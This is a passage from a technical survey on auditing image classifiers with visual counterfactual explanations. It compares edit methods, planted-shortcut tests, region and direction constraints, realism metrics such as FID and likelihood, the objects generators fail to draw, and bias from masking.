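One could check an edit with several classifiers, as *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) does with a committee trained on the same data. This reduces the influence of any one network, but all of them may have learned the same faint patterns. A network trained differently might be a better check. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that adversarial examples transfer poorly between a network trained on labels and one trained by contrastive learning, which teaches a network to recognise altered versions of the same image without labels.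 A contrastive network would be less likely to accept edits that rely on brittle patterns, though it might also reject edits to a shortcut that can be learned only from labelled data.

### A test with planted dependencies

A more direct check compares the edits with a dependence that is already known. Bender and colleagues' second measure does this with two features, such as the square and its background. They divide the rate at which the counterfactuals change the dominant feature by the rate at which the classifier follows it, so 100% means the edits reflect the classifier's priorities.

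On the squares, SCE scored 104%, ACE 37%, FastDiME 7% and DiME 0%. On the tagged faces, FastDiME scored 87%, SCE 82%, DiME 75% and ACE 70%. FastDiME came first there even though few of its flips on those faces had carried over to other networks. An edit can apparently change the right feature and still flip only one network, perhaps because it changes the feature too little, or because the flip also depends on something else in the edit.

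Planting the same shortcut at several strengths would help to settle this question. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) planted patches, backgrounds and colours in this way to study methods that use explanations to guide a classifier's training. The link between better accuracy and less reliance on the shortcut was clear for patches and backgrounds but weaker for colours, so a test of counterfactuals should include a shortcut that, like colour, is spread across the whole image.

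The copyright tag would be a good place to start, because adding it to a photograph or leaving it out doesn't require a generator. Researchers would train some classifiers on data in which the tag is unrelated to smiling and others on data in which it predicts smiling 70%, 90% or 98% of the time. Running each classifier on the same photographs with and without the tag would show the tag's exact effect on that classifier. They would then make counterfactuals with several kinds of generator, using both the ordinary gradient and a smoothed one for each.

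If edits made with the ordinary gradient and a good generator changed the tag about as often as the tag mattered to the classifier, the manifold constraint would be enough on its own. If only edits made with the smoothed gradient did so, the constraint would have to be combined with smoothing. If edits often changed the tag for a classifier that doesn't use it, the generator or the surrogate would have to be causing the change.

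Exact pasting would also show how much of each flip is adversarial. Suppose a generator removes the tag and the "smiling" score falls by 3.0, but removing only the tag, by exact pasting, lowers it by 1.0. The other 2.0 must come from something else in the generator's edit. If people who compare the two pictures can find no other difference, that part of the edit is adversarial, however realistic the result looks.

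In a small experiment of this sort in the 2026 study, Bender and colleagues selected training photographs so that fireboats had a visible water jet and lifeboats did not. Their method ranked the water jet first among the features that could change the classifier's answer. A simple approximation of the classifier had predicted that editing the jet would flip the answer in 444 cases. The real classifier's answer flipped in 109 of these, and in 92 of those the edit had also changed the jet as intended. For another candidate feature, only 4 of 309 predicted flips passed both checks.

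This result is encouraging, but it covers only one shortcut, at one strength, with one generator. The experiment also used the same water-jet detector to select the photographs and to make the edits, an advantage the method would not have with an unknown shortcut. The paper calls for a study in which people judge unselected edits from every method without knowing which method made them. Combined with planted shortcuts, such a study could show whether the changes people notice are the ones that flip the classifier.

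## Can an edit change one attribute and leave the rest alone?

An edit that alters two attributes can look realistic and change several classifiers' predictions without showing which attribute mattered. Such edits are likely whenever the generator's training photographs rarely show one attribute without the other.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis*, built an extreme case. They selected CelebA photographs so that a classifier for "young" would come to depend on bangs, meaning hair over the forehead:

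| | Bangs | No bangs |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 10,000 | 100 |
| Not young | 100 | 10,000 |

In 99% of these photographs, the person is either young with bangs or older without them. Only the other 200 show a young person without bangs or an older person with them.

Suppose an auditor edits a picture of a young woman with bangs, and the classifier switches to "not young". If nothing else changed, the conclusion depends on which of four edits the generator made:

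| | Bangs kept | Bangs removed |
|---|---|---|
| Still looks young | Neither attribute explains the flip, so the edit may be adversarial | The classifier depends on bangs, a shortcut |
| Looks older | The classifier depends on age, as it should | Only the pair claim holds, since either change or both together may have caused the flip |

A generator that matches the distribution of these photographs will tend to produce images that belong in the bottom right cell. Suppose a classifier responds only to bangs. Guidance steers the generator towards probable images with the label "not young", which this classifier gives to all 10,100 faces without bangs. Of these faces, 10,000 belong to older people, so a generator that reproduced the proportions exactly would make the woman look older 99% of the time, even though age has no effect on the classifier.

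A penalty for differing from the original favours the smaller edit. The older face's log probability is higher by $\ln(10{,}000/100) \approx 4.6$. If the penalty for ageing her exceeds this, removing only the bangs becomes the more probable edit. Whether the woman ages therefore depends on the penalty weight the auditor chose, since the classifier is the same in both cases.

One solution is to train the generator on other photographs. Luo and colleagues used a StyleGAN2 trained on a separate collection of faces, which did not contain the link they had planted. Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, object to generators trained on far more data than the classifier, because they can add attributes that the classifier never encountered and shouldn't be expected to handle correctly. This is a fair objection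 to blaming the classifier for its mistakes, but an auditor who wants to know what the classifier will do with young people without bangs still needs pictures of them, however few were in its training data.

### Measuring what else changed

Luo and colleagues built ZOOM, which takes a list of attributes described in words and searches for edits to those attributes that change a classifier's prediction. To check that each edit changes mainly the intended attribute, they edited 1,000 images for one attribute at a time and recorded how CLIP's score for every attribute changed. They averaged these changes into an attribute confusion matrix, with a column for each edited attribute and a row for each measured one. The largest changes were mostly on the diagonal, where the measured attribute is the edited one.

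Small off-diagonal values can still account for much of an edit's effect on the classifier's score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an edit removes one unit of bangs and adds 0.2 units of age, and that the score falls by 0.5 per unit of bangs removed and by 5 per unit of age added. Removing the bangs then lowers the score by 0.5 and the added age lowers it by 1.0, so two thirds of the drop comes from the smaller change.

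ZOOM also uses CLIP to find the edits, so CLIP can't provide an independent check on them. The system subtracts CLIP's code for "a face" from its code for, say, "a face with eyeglasses", and looks for the StyleGAN2 coordinates that move CLIP's code for the image in the same direction. If CLIP's code for bangs also reflected youthful skin, ZOOM would change the skin too, and a check using CLIP would treat that change as part of the bangs. Luo and colleagues say they assume CLIP is unbiased.

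Luo and colleagues also compared ZOOM with AttGAN, a generator trained on 15 labelled attributes. With both methods, bangs had the largest effect on the classifier built to depend on them, but the other attributes had smaller effects with AttGAN than with ZOOM. They think AttGAN separates attributes better. If so, some of the effects measured with ZOOM for the other attributes came from unintended changes.

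A simpler measure is the mean number of attributes changed. A separate network predicts CelebA's 40 attributes before and after each edit, and the number of predictions that differ is averaged over all edits. This measure misses attribute amplification and any change that has no label, such as a new kind of earring.

The separate network may also have learned the correlations it is supposed to detect. If it were trained on Luo and colleagues' 20,200 photographs, it could predict age with 99% accuracy from bangs alone. It would then classify a person as older when an edit removed their bangs, and it would miss real ageing when the bangs remained. Testing it on the 200 exceptions would reveal these errors, which its high overall accuracy would hide.

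### Confining the edit to a region

If two attributes occupy different parts of a picture, an auditor can preserve one by holding its pixels constant while editing the other. For example, an edit confined to the lower face can add a beard to a blond man but cannot darken the hair on his head.

Sobieski and colleagues argue that explanations need this kind of limit because of confirmation bias. In their example, an older method edits a photograph of a jay until a classifier labels it "bulbul", another bird. The edit changes the head, the feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption. A viewer who already believes that the classifier looks at heads can easily find support for this. Sobieski and colleagues instead make one edit confined to the head and another confined to the body, so a viewer knows which region contains the change that flipped the label.

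ACE also uses a mask, but derives it from an edit it has already made. Here the auditor can choose the region beforehand, either by hand or with a program that outlines a named object, or can take it from a heatmap of the classifier's responses. The classifier then guides what the generator draws inside that region.

The generator is a Schrödinger bridge, a random process that turns one distribution of images into another while departing as little as possible from undirected random motion. This one leads from photographs with a patch of noise to complete photographs. Sobieski and colleagues use a version with no randomness after the initial noise:

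1. They make a copy $x_1$ of the photograph $x^*$ with noise in the region, and start from the mixture $x^* + \tau(x_1 - x^*)$. With $\tau = 0.6$, a pixel in the region keeps 40% of its original value. Pixels outside the region do not change, because $x_1$ and $x^*$ are equal there.
2. The bridge predicts the completed picture $\hat{x}_0$, and the classifier's gradient on that prediction shows how to raise the score for the target label.
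3. They smooth this gradient over successive steps and divide it by the length of the first one, which gives $g$.
4. They combine the prediction with the current image $x_n$, after pushing the latter towards the target label:

$$x_{n-1} = \mu\,\hat{x}_0 + (1-\mu)\,(x_n + s\,g)$$

$s$ sets the strength of the guidance. The weight $\mu$ grows during the process, so the classifier has most influence early, when the generator sets the overall structure, and little in the last steps, when guidance could add adversarial detail. The classifier receives the intact surroundings throughout, whereas an ordinary diffusion model starts with noise across much or all of the picture.

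When it edited regions covering a tenth of the picture, the method flipped the classifier's label between "zebra" and "sorrel", a reddish-brown horse, for 94.7% of photographs. DVCE flipped 57.8%. The method's images were also closer to the originals on a standard measure of realism (8.0 versus 33.1, lower is better), though Sobieski and colleagues warn that keeping most of the original pixels may skew that score.

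On CelebA, their edits to smiles changed 2.24 attributes on average, the fewest of any method compared. But they also had the largest "correlation difference", at 2.78, compared with 1.73 for the best version of ACE. This measure, introduced with DiME, compares how attributes change together in the edits with how they occur together in the data. An edit that changes only the smile therefore does well on the attribute count but badly on correlation difference, although this pattern was less clear for edits to age.

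### What a region leaves open

The region method was tested on regions that should matter less to the classifier. The choice of each region ignored the half of the pixels that the heatmap rated most important. The edits still flipped the classifier's prediction for 78.5% of the zebra and sorrel images, 93.1% of the cheetah and cougar images, and 94.6% of the Egyptian and Persian cat images.

If a guided generator can flip the label by redrawing almost any region, a flip shows that some content in that region can change the classifier's answer, not that the classifier relied on what was there before. Sobieski and colleagues present this ability as evidence of the method's versatility, but for an audit it is a reason for caution. A control would help, such as redrawing the same region without guidance and comparing the change in score.

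In their user study, 13 of 15 people with a background in machine learning found the confined edits more useful for understanding the classifier. One reason they gave was that these edits agreed better with human intuition. We would also expect that answer if the edits confirmed what people already believed, so the study doesn't settle the question of confirmation bias either.

A region can also contain several attributes. The bird's head includes its eye, beak and plumage, and the generator may change all three. Sobieski and colleagues add that a red eye might matter only in combination with something elsewhere in the image, so even an edit that changes only the eye could mislead people who assume the eye alone changed the classifier's output.

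*Simple Localized Counterfactuals for Visual Explanation* (2026) tries to limit the changes within a region by penalising edits that alter many learned features at once. It scores the results from −1 to 1 by how quickly the classifier's answer changes as the edited pixels are copied into the original, starting with those that changed most. The penalty raised the score from 0.70 to 0.76 for smiles in CelebA, but lowered it slightly for age in a higher-resolution version of the dataset. A high score means that a few pixels account for the change in the classifier's answer, but those pixels could still show several attributes.

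Correlations in the data also affect edits confined to one region of the image. CelebA has few blond men, so a generator that fills in the lower half of a blond person's face will seldom draw a beard unless the classifier guides it to. This produces a failed edit, which is better than a misleading one. Attributes such as age and sex show all over the face, so confining the edit to one region can't separate them.

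### Separating directions instead of regions

DiVE, which Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (2021), looks for several different edits to the same image. It encodes the image with an autoencoder trained to keep the numbers in its code statistically independent. It then searches for several small changes to the code, $\epsilon_1, \dots, \epsilon_n$, that each give the classifier's target answer. To keep these changes distinct, it adds a penalty that grows with

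$$\sum_{i \neq j} \left(\frac{\epsilon_i \cdot \epsilon_j}{\lVert\epsilon_i\rVert\,\lVert\epsilon_j\rVert}\right)^2$$

which is zero when all the changes are at right angles to each other. DiVE can also block the parts of the code that affect the classifier most. This stops every explanation of a smile classifier from simply adding or removing a smile.

A version of DiVE changed 4.63 attributes on average in the comparison on CelebA smiles, about twice as many as the region method. Choosing directions of change that are at right angles to each other isn't enough on its own to ensure that each one affects a single attribute. Bender and Morik (2026) illustrate this in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* with the position of a square in a picture. Horizontal and vertical movements are at right angles, but so are the two diagonal movements, and each diagonal movement changes both coordinates.

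Correlated data make the diagonal directions more likely. Suppose a model stores age and bangs as two numbers, each +1 or −1, which agree in 99% of images. Singular value decomposition (SVD), a common way to find directions without labels, first finds the direction in which the data vary most. Here that is the diagonal along which age and bangs change together, which accounts for 99% of the variance. The second direction changes them in opposite ways, so neither direction changes one attribute alone.

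### Disentangled diffusion autoencoders

Bender and Morik's method, DiDAE, edits images using a foundation model, a large network trained for general use, such as CLIP. The model turns an image into a code $z$, and a dictionary supplies directions in which to change $z$. A diffusion decoder then generates the edited image. A second code preserves what $z$ leaves out, such as pose and texture.

The dictionary can come from SVD or from labels. With labels, they use a method called orthogonal Procrustes, which looks for directions at right angles whose coefficients match the labels as closely as possible:

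$$\min_{\Omega}\; \lVert Z\Omega - S \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Omega^\top\Omega = I$$

Here $Z$ holds the images' codes, $S$ their labels and $\Omega$ the directions. In the example with age and bangs, this recovers the two attributes exactly. But if the model stored bangs as ±2 instead of ±1, the correlation between the attributes would tilt both directions by about 18°, and each edit would change both attributes. The directions would not tilt if the attributes were uncorrelated.

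To explain a classifier, DiDAE first approximates it with a linear function $w^\top z$. The first version then moved along each direction $v_k$ until this score had the same size and the opposite sign:

$$\delta = -2\,\frac{w^\top z}{w^\top v_k}\,v_k$$

For a score of 1, a direction with $w^\top v_k = 0.5$ requires a step of length 4, while one with $w^\top v_k = 0.01$ requires a step of length 200. A long enough step along almost any direction can therefore flip the approximate classifier, even if the classifier barely depends on that direction, but the decoder may not produce a sensible image from such an extreme code.

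The later paper by Bender and colleagues limits each step to the range of coefficients found in a set of real images. This is looser than requiring realism, because each coefficient must be plausible but their combination can be rare. For example, a young face without bangs is allowed even if the data contain very few. The method isolates attributes better but loses some of the protection that the manifold constraint was meant to provide.

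The paper compares DiDAE with SCE, which separates its edits by masking areas it has already changed. Higher scores are better:

| | Squares, SCE | Squares, DiDAE | Blond hair, SCE | Blond hair, DiDAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits concentrate on few features | 84.0 | 75.5 | 29.5 | 61.1 |
| Edits to the same image differ | 73.3 | 66.1 | 22.8 | 71.8 |

On the squares, where the square and background occupy different places, SCE concentrated its edits better, but the scores for difference varied too much between runs to favour either method. On the faces, where hair colour and sex overlap, DiDAE did much better on both measures. These results fit the idea that editing by region suits attributes with their own place in the picture, while editing along a direction suits those without one, though SCE's face results come from a single run. DiDAE was also faster on the faces, making about 14 counterfactuals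 a second compared with 0.02 for SCE.

However, DiDAE flips fewer images. In the first paper, 42.0% of its attempts on blond hair flipped both the classifier and its copy, compared with 92.0% for SCE. In the later paper, the figures were 58.9% and 96.5%. Bender and colleagues point out that if a classifier relies about equally on two attributes, changing only one may not be enough to flip it. A method that changes both will flip it more reliably. Ranking methods by flip rate can therefore favour those that are worse at isolating attributes.

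### Directions and human concepts

Large dictionaries often come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each image with a few entries from a long list of directions. Bender and colleagues used an existing list of 6,144 directions to study a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars. One of the directions that most often changed the classifier's prediction was automatically named "tracks". Edits along it often replaced the whole scene with a view down a receding track, sometimes with no train at all, which the classifier labelled "freight car". Although the name suggests a single attribute, the edit also changes the viewpoint, the layout and the train.

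A shortcut for retraining classifiers gives some idea of how often directions mix attributes. A person looks at a sample of edits along each direction and decides once whether that direction is spurious, instead of judging every edited image. On the squares, the shortcut worked as well as judging each image, removing 80.1% of the classifier's errors while judging each image removed 79.2%. On blond hair, the shortcut removed 20.9% and judging each image removed 32.7%. Bender and colleagues attribute this gap to directions being less cleanly separated on the faces.

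One concept can also be spread over several directions. In another test, Bender and colleagues deleted the spurious direction from the foundation model's code and retrained a simple classifier on what remained. For blond hair, this removed 22.6% of the errors, while retraining on counterfactuals removed 70.6%. They conclude that the foundation model stores the same concept redundantly, so an auditor who finds no effect along one direction for "male" could miss an effect along another.

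When DiDAE ranks directions, it re-encodes each edited image and checks that the intended coefficient moved the right way. It does not require the other coefficients to stay the same, so an edit that changed several attributes can pass. Recording all the coefficients would show more of these side effects, but people would still have to look at the images to learn what each coefficient means.

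## How realism is measured and what generators leave out

Papers on counterfactual images usually report a realism score. As Bender and colleagues point out, nobody can check directly whether an image lies on the manifold of realistic images, because nobody can write that manifold down. Each score is therefore a proxy that compares the edited image with something else, such as a set of photographs, a second network's reconstruction or a person's expectations.

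### Comparing sets of images

The most common score is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. Researchers pass the real and the edited images through a network trained to recognise objects, and record the list of features it computes for each image. They then compare the averages $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the two sets:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\!\left[\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2\sqrt{\Sigma_1\Sigma_2}\right]$$

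With a single feature, FID is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Lower is better. Because FID also compares covariances, it rises when the generated images lack variety, as they did with the GAN that turned nearly every brain scan into the same picture.

FID describes a whole set of images rather than any one of them, so a single distorted face among thousands hardly changes the averages. FID also doesn't account for which edit belongs to which original. As Hvilshøj and colleagues note, a generator could therefore score well by producing realistic images unrelated to its inputs.

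Counterfactuals also get an unfairly good FID (lower is better), because most of their pixels come from the real photographs they are compared with. Jeanneret and colleagues therefore split the set of photographs in two, edit one half and compare it with the other, and average over ten such splits. On high-resolution CelebA faces edited for smiles, ordinary FID was 3.2 for ACE and 18.1 for DiME. The split version gave 20.2 for ACE and 27.7 for DiME, so much of ACE's lead came from leaving more of the picture unchanged. For age, another version of ACE scored better than DiME on ordinary FID (16.4 against 18.7) but slightly worse on the split version (28.2 against 27.8).

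Very small changes can also produce a misleadingly good score. On handwritten digits, Hvilshøj and colleagues computed a version of FID, where lower is better, from a digit classifier's features. A plain gradient search scored 50.2 and a generative method 90.7, although people would find it harder to recognise the intended digit in the gradient search's images. On faces, the generative method scored better.

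### Scoring one image at a time

IM1 and IM2 use autoencoders, which reconstruct familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. Suppose an edit $c$ is meant to move an image from class $p$ to class $q$. With $AE_p$ and $AE_q$ trained on one class each, $AE$ trained on all classes, and $\epsilon$ a tiny number that prevents division by zero,

$$\text{IM1}(c)=\frac{\lVert c-AE_q(c)\rVert^2}{\lVert c-AE_p(c)\rVert^2+\epsilon}, \qquad \text{IM2}(c)=\frac{\lVert AE_q(c)-AE(c)\rVert^2}{\lVert c\rVert_1+\epsilon}$$

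A low IM1 means that the target class's autoencoder reconstructs the edit better than the original class's does. Because IM1 is a ratio, it doesn't show whether either reconstruction was good. Errors of 9 and 10 give the same score as errors of 900 and 1,000, so an image that resembles neither class can look acceptable. Hvilshøj and colleagues found that IM2 gave a better score to an almost completely black image than to a recognisable 8, presumably because the black image contained so little to reconstruct. On faces, IM1 was slightly better for the gradient search (0.98) than for the generative method (1.03), although the gradient search's images were less realistic.

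A simpler approach measures how far an edit is from its $k$ nearest training images. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, define it as

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert c-x_{(i)}\rVert$$

A catalogue of evaluation measures from DFKI, a German AI research centre, lists many variants. Some use only images of the target class, and others divide by the typical distance between two random images. Pixel distances are a poor guide for photographs, since moving a face slightly to the left changes thousands of pixels. If $k$ is 1, an exact copy of a training image gets a perfect score. Developers of medical image generators treat such closeness as a warning sign. For *Expert Validation of Synthetic Cervical Spine Radiographs* (2025), two reviewers examined the 100 most similar pairs of real and generated X-rays for signs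 that the generator had memorised patients, and found none.

### Likelihood under a flow

Flow models can calculate how probable an image is, which seems to be exactly what a test of realism needs. Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows*, build this into the search itself. Their method, PLACE, encodes a photograph as $z$ and looks for a new code $z'$ that flips the classifier and stays close to $z$. It also adds the penalty

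$$-\log p_F(z' \mid y')$$

where $p_F$ is the flow's density for codes of the target class $y'$. They compared PLACE with two older methods that also search through an autoencoder's codes. All three flipped every CelebA smile:

| Method | Log density (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) | LPIPS distance from original (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLACE | −1,951 | 124 | 0.21 |
| CLARITY | −2,210 | 105 | 0.24 |
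| REVISE | −1,909 | 443 | 0.95 |

REVISE has the most probable latent codes but by far the worst images. PLACE has the best density on handwritten digits, but density is the quantity it optimises.

An image can have high probability without being realistic, because the most probable outcome need not be a typical one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but nobody will ever see that sequence. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024), Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg looked for the images to which diffusion models give the highest likelihood. They found blurry pictures and cartoons, although the training data contained no cartoons. Blurring a photograph of a face always raised its likelihood. Across 1,344 faces blurred to different degrees, likelihood had a 97% correlation with how little information the image contained, measured by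 compressed file size. *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models* (2022) reports a similar problem with a flow model, which gave very high likelihoods to sketches even though they were poorly represented in its training data.

A search that maximises likelihood may therefore remove detail from the image. Erasing a small watermark or an earring could make the image more probable whether or not the classifier responds to that detail, and a viewer would then see a change caused by the density term.

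Density and nearest-neighbour scores also penalise the images an auditor most needs. An auditor testing whether a classifier confuses beards with hair colour needs images of bearded blond men, which score badly because the training data contain so few of them.

### Asking people

*Perceptual Evaluation of GANs and Diffusion Models for Generating X-rays* (2025) reports a study in which participants judged whether a chest X-ray was real and, separately, whether its visible features matched the abnormality it was supposed to show. The second judgment is more useful to an auditor, but it doesn't show what else the generator changed.

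People also can't see what a classifier uses. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations, and stress that an explanation can be plausible to people without being faithful to the model, and vice versa. When an explanation looks strange, a person can't tell whether the method failed or the model is flawed. For example, a classifier might learn to recognise hospitals by the metal tokens in their X-rays, and use this to predict pneumonia. A doctor might dismiss an edit that changes the prediction from "healthy" to "pneumonia" by adding a token, even though it would be the correct explanation for that classifier.

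Automatic scores don't predict people's opinions very well either. Liedeker and colleagues had 167 people rate 85 counterfactuals for accuracy, plausibility and three other qualities, and compared the ratings with seven automatic measures. The correlations were generally weak and varied between datasets, and combining measures didn't reliably help. The study is indirect evidence about images, because its counterfactuals were rows in tables about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. It also could reliably detect only strong correlations.

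### Five methods and every target class

Most comparisons choose one target label per image. In *Does Target Class Matter?*, Kareem, Bosman and colleagues (2026) used every other class as a target for each of 100 images. They tested five methods on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, with nine classifier architectures. The alibi-CF method searches through pixels, while Min-Edit, C-Min-Edit and PIECE search through a GAN's latent codes. The fifth, alibi-Proto-CF, uses an autoencoder to move the image towards a typical member of the target class.

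| Method | Digits, attempts that succeeded | Digits, images with at least one success | CIFAR-10, attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-Min-Edit | 69% | 99% | 99% |
| Min-Edit | 62% | 98% | 98% |
| PIECE | 27% | 79% | 75% |
| alibi-CF | 61% | 77% | 92% |
| alibi-Proto-CF | 67% | 100% | 66% |

On the digits, PIECE succeeded 79% of the time if any new label counts, but only 27% of the time if a particular label is required. It turned 57% of 4s into 9s but only 9% of 7s into 6s. Kareem and colleagues trace the failures to time limits, overly restrictive search settings, and bugs in the published code, so a failed search for a particular label is not much evidence about the classifier.

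They also propose a measure of realism that needs no generator. Moran's $I$, which comes from statistics on maps, measures how similar neighbouring pixels are:

$$I=\frac{n}{W}\cdot\frac{\sum_i\sum_j w_{ij}(x_i-\bar{x})(x_j-\bar{x})}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}$$

Here $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$, $\bar{x}$ the average brightness and $n$ the number of pixels. The weight $w_{ij}$ is 1 if pixel $j$ is one of the eight around pixel $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $W$ is the sum of the weights. Smooth images score close to 1, and static scores around 0. In one example, a handwritten 7 scored 0.72, and an edit that left a checkerboard pattern in one corner scored 0.45. $I$ is therefore a quick way to filter out obvious damage, but, as with likelihood, blurred images probably score higher.

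The realism measures barely agreed. Kareem and colleagues compared IM1 with the average structural similarity between an edit and real images of its target class. The rank correlation was 0.01 over 22,877 digit edits and −0.07 over 12,353 CIFAR-10 edits. Moran's $I$ agreed slightly better with structural similarity, at 0.26 on the digits and 0.17 on CIFAR-10. On the digits, alibi-Proto-CF had the best average IM1 of the five methods but the worst structural similarity and the worst Moran's $I$. Its search already minimises an autoencoder's reconstruction error, which may explain why it does well on IM1, a score based on autoencoders. Researchers could probably make a particular method rank first by choosing a suitable measure of realism.

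### Objects that a generator never draws

These scores measure only the images a generator produced, so they don't show what it failed to produce. If a classifier depends on something the generator never learned to draw, a search through the generator can't reveal that dependence.

In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) studied such omissions in GANs trained on photographs of churches and bedrooms. They used a network to label every pixel with one of 336 kinds of object, then compared the area each kind covered in 10,000 generated and 10,000 real pictures. The church GAN produced too few people, cars and fences. It left them out rather than drawing them badly, and filled the space with a plausible church.

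To see what a generator leaves out of individual photographs, Bau and colleagues split the generator into early layers and later layers, $G_f$. $G_f$ can produce every image that the whole generator can, so if $G_f$ can't reproduce something, neither can the whole generator. They searched for the input to $G_f$ that best reproduced a real photograph, and large human figures were missing from the results. This test can miss omissions, because $G_f$ may reproduce an object, such as a fence, that the whole generator would never produce.

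*On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) distinguishes precision, the ability to generate plausible samples, from recall, the ability to cover the full diversity of the data. A GAN that draws only a few kinds of image very well can have high precision but low recall.

FID does depend on recall, but only weakly when the missing object is rare. Suppose a feature equals 1 in images with a watermark and 0 in the rest, and is independent of the other features. If 1% of real images have the watermark and the generator never draws it, the feature's mean differs by 0.01 between real and generated images, and its standard deviation by about 0.1. This adds about 0.01 to the FID, while the scores quoted above range from 3.2 to 443.

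### Omissions in diffusion models

Diffusion models cover more of their training data than the GANs of 2019 did, but they also leave things out. In *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025) trained models on 54,000 captioned pictures of one coloured shape behind another, and made one concept, such as a red shape at the back, steadily rarer. The models' ability to draw it on request declined slowly until about 1% of the pictures contained it, and then collapsed. They saw a similar threshold with hats and gender in CelebA.

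Blond men make up 0.9% of CelebA's training pictures, but that is 1,387 photographs, more than the approximately 540 pictures at the threshold in the experiment with shapes. It isn't clear whether the share or the number of pictures matters more.

Captions also had a large effect. When the captions left out an attribute, such as the colour of the shape at the back, models asked to draw it got it right about as often as chance. People who write captions probably seldom mention watermarks or scanner artefacts.

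Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues recovered some of the missing concepts by steering, which adds a learned vector to the model's internal representation. Steering put a square in front in more than half the attempts, even when no training picture had one there. A search guided by a classifier resembles steering more than prompting, so it may reach attributes that a prompt can't. But the researchers learned their vectors from example images of the target, which an auditor looking for an unknown shortcut doesn't have.

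Newer and larger models still leave things out. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) describes models that reliably draw single objects but not several together. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reduces omissions by intervening on a signal inside the model, but this sometimes produces too many copies of an object. *AURAD* (2025), which introduces a rival method, reports that two existing chest X-ray generators tend to lose or blur some signs of disease, and that earlier methods often miss small nodules and subtle fractures.

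### What a missing finding is worth

Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that a classifier does or doesn't use a watermark, and no counterfactual changes one. Let $s$ be the chance that the search would have changed the watermark if the classifier used it, and ignore false alarms. The probability that the classifier uses it is then

$$\frac{1-s}{2-s}$$

With $s = 0.9$, this is 9%, so the auditor has learned a good deal, but with $s = 0.1$ it is 47%, close to the auditor's starting estimate.

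No realism score estimates $s$. One can estimate it by training classifiers to depend on the watermark and counting how often the search finds it. A quicker check is to encode and decode photographs that have the watermark, without any edit. If the watermark disappears, the generator has failed the composition axiom, and the search is unlikely to find the watermark. Running the classifier on both versions also shows whether losing the watermark changes its score. This check works only for features that someone already suspects. Comparing the areas of objects, as Bau and colleagues did, can also reveal omissions nobody suspected, provided the labelling network recognises the object.

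### Scores that bear on an attribute claim

An attribute claim needs evidence about what changed. Hvilshøj and colleagues propose a score for this, the label variation score. For each label $l$, they train a separate classifier $o_l$ and measure how much its prediction differs between an original $x$ and its counterfactual $c(x)$:

$$\text{LVS}_l=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X} d_{JS}\big[o_l(x)\,\|\,o_l(c(x))\big]$$

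where $X$ is the set of test images and $d_{JS}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two predictions are the same. They tested it on digits with random labels, where only a coloured mark in the top left corner showed the label. A good counterfactual should change the mark and leave the digit alone. The generative method's score for the digit was zero, while two gradient-based methods had changed pixels that belonged to the digit.

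FID, IM1, IM2, nearest-neighbour distance, likelihood and Moran's $I$ couldn't show what a classifier depends on even if they measured realism perfectly, because an edit can change the digit and still look realistic. They can show that an edited image is too damaged to interpret. The label variation score shows which labelled attributes changed, and people who compare the original and edited images can identify some changes that have no label. To find out which of these changes flipped the classifier's prediction, the auditor has to undo them one at a time and rerun the classifier.

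## How other ways of editing images compare

A counterfactual search through a generator is only one way to test what an image classifier depends on. Researchers can also black out or redraw part of a picture, copy parts of another photograph into it, or describe a change in words to an image editor. They can also build the scene in a graphics program, create an image starting from noise, or use real photographs taken under different conditions.

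A bird classifier helps show the differences between these editing methods. Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset by pasting cut-out birds onto photographs of places. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds have a water background and 95% of the landbirds have a land background. A classifier trained to tell the two groups apart could rely on the bird, the background or both, and an auditor wants to know whether it uses the background.

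### Masking and blurring

The simplest test is to paint the background black and run the classifier again. If its output changes from "waterbird" to "landbird", the cause may be the missing water, or it may be the black pixels, which are also input to the classifier.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured this effect by blacking out small squares in ImageNet photographs. They used a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, which slides small filters across the whole image. When they covered parts of a flatworm photograph, the network labelled it "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which squares were black. When they blacked out a random half of every picture, its answers shifted towards a few categories such as "maze" and "carton". Its answers also changed quickly when they blacked out the least relevant squares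 first. Once a quarter of the picture was black, the new labels were mostly unrelated to what was still visible.

This missingness bias also affects tools that rely on masking. LIME, for example, masks regions of an image to estimate how much each one matters. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight fill colours and found that the regions it ranked highest for different colours overlapped barely more than randomly chosen regions would. They also found that masking LIME's top regions changed the network's answer no sooner than masking random ones.

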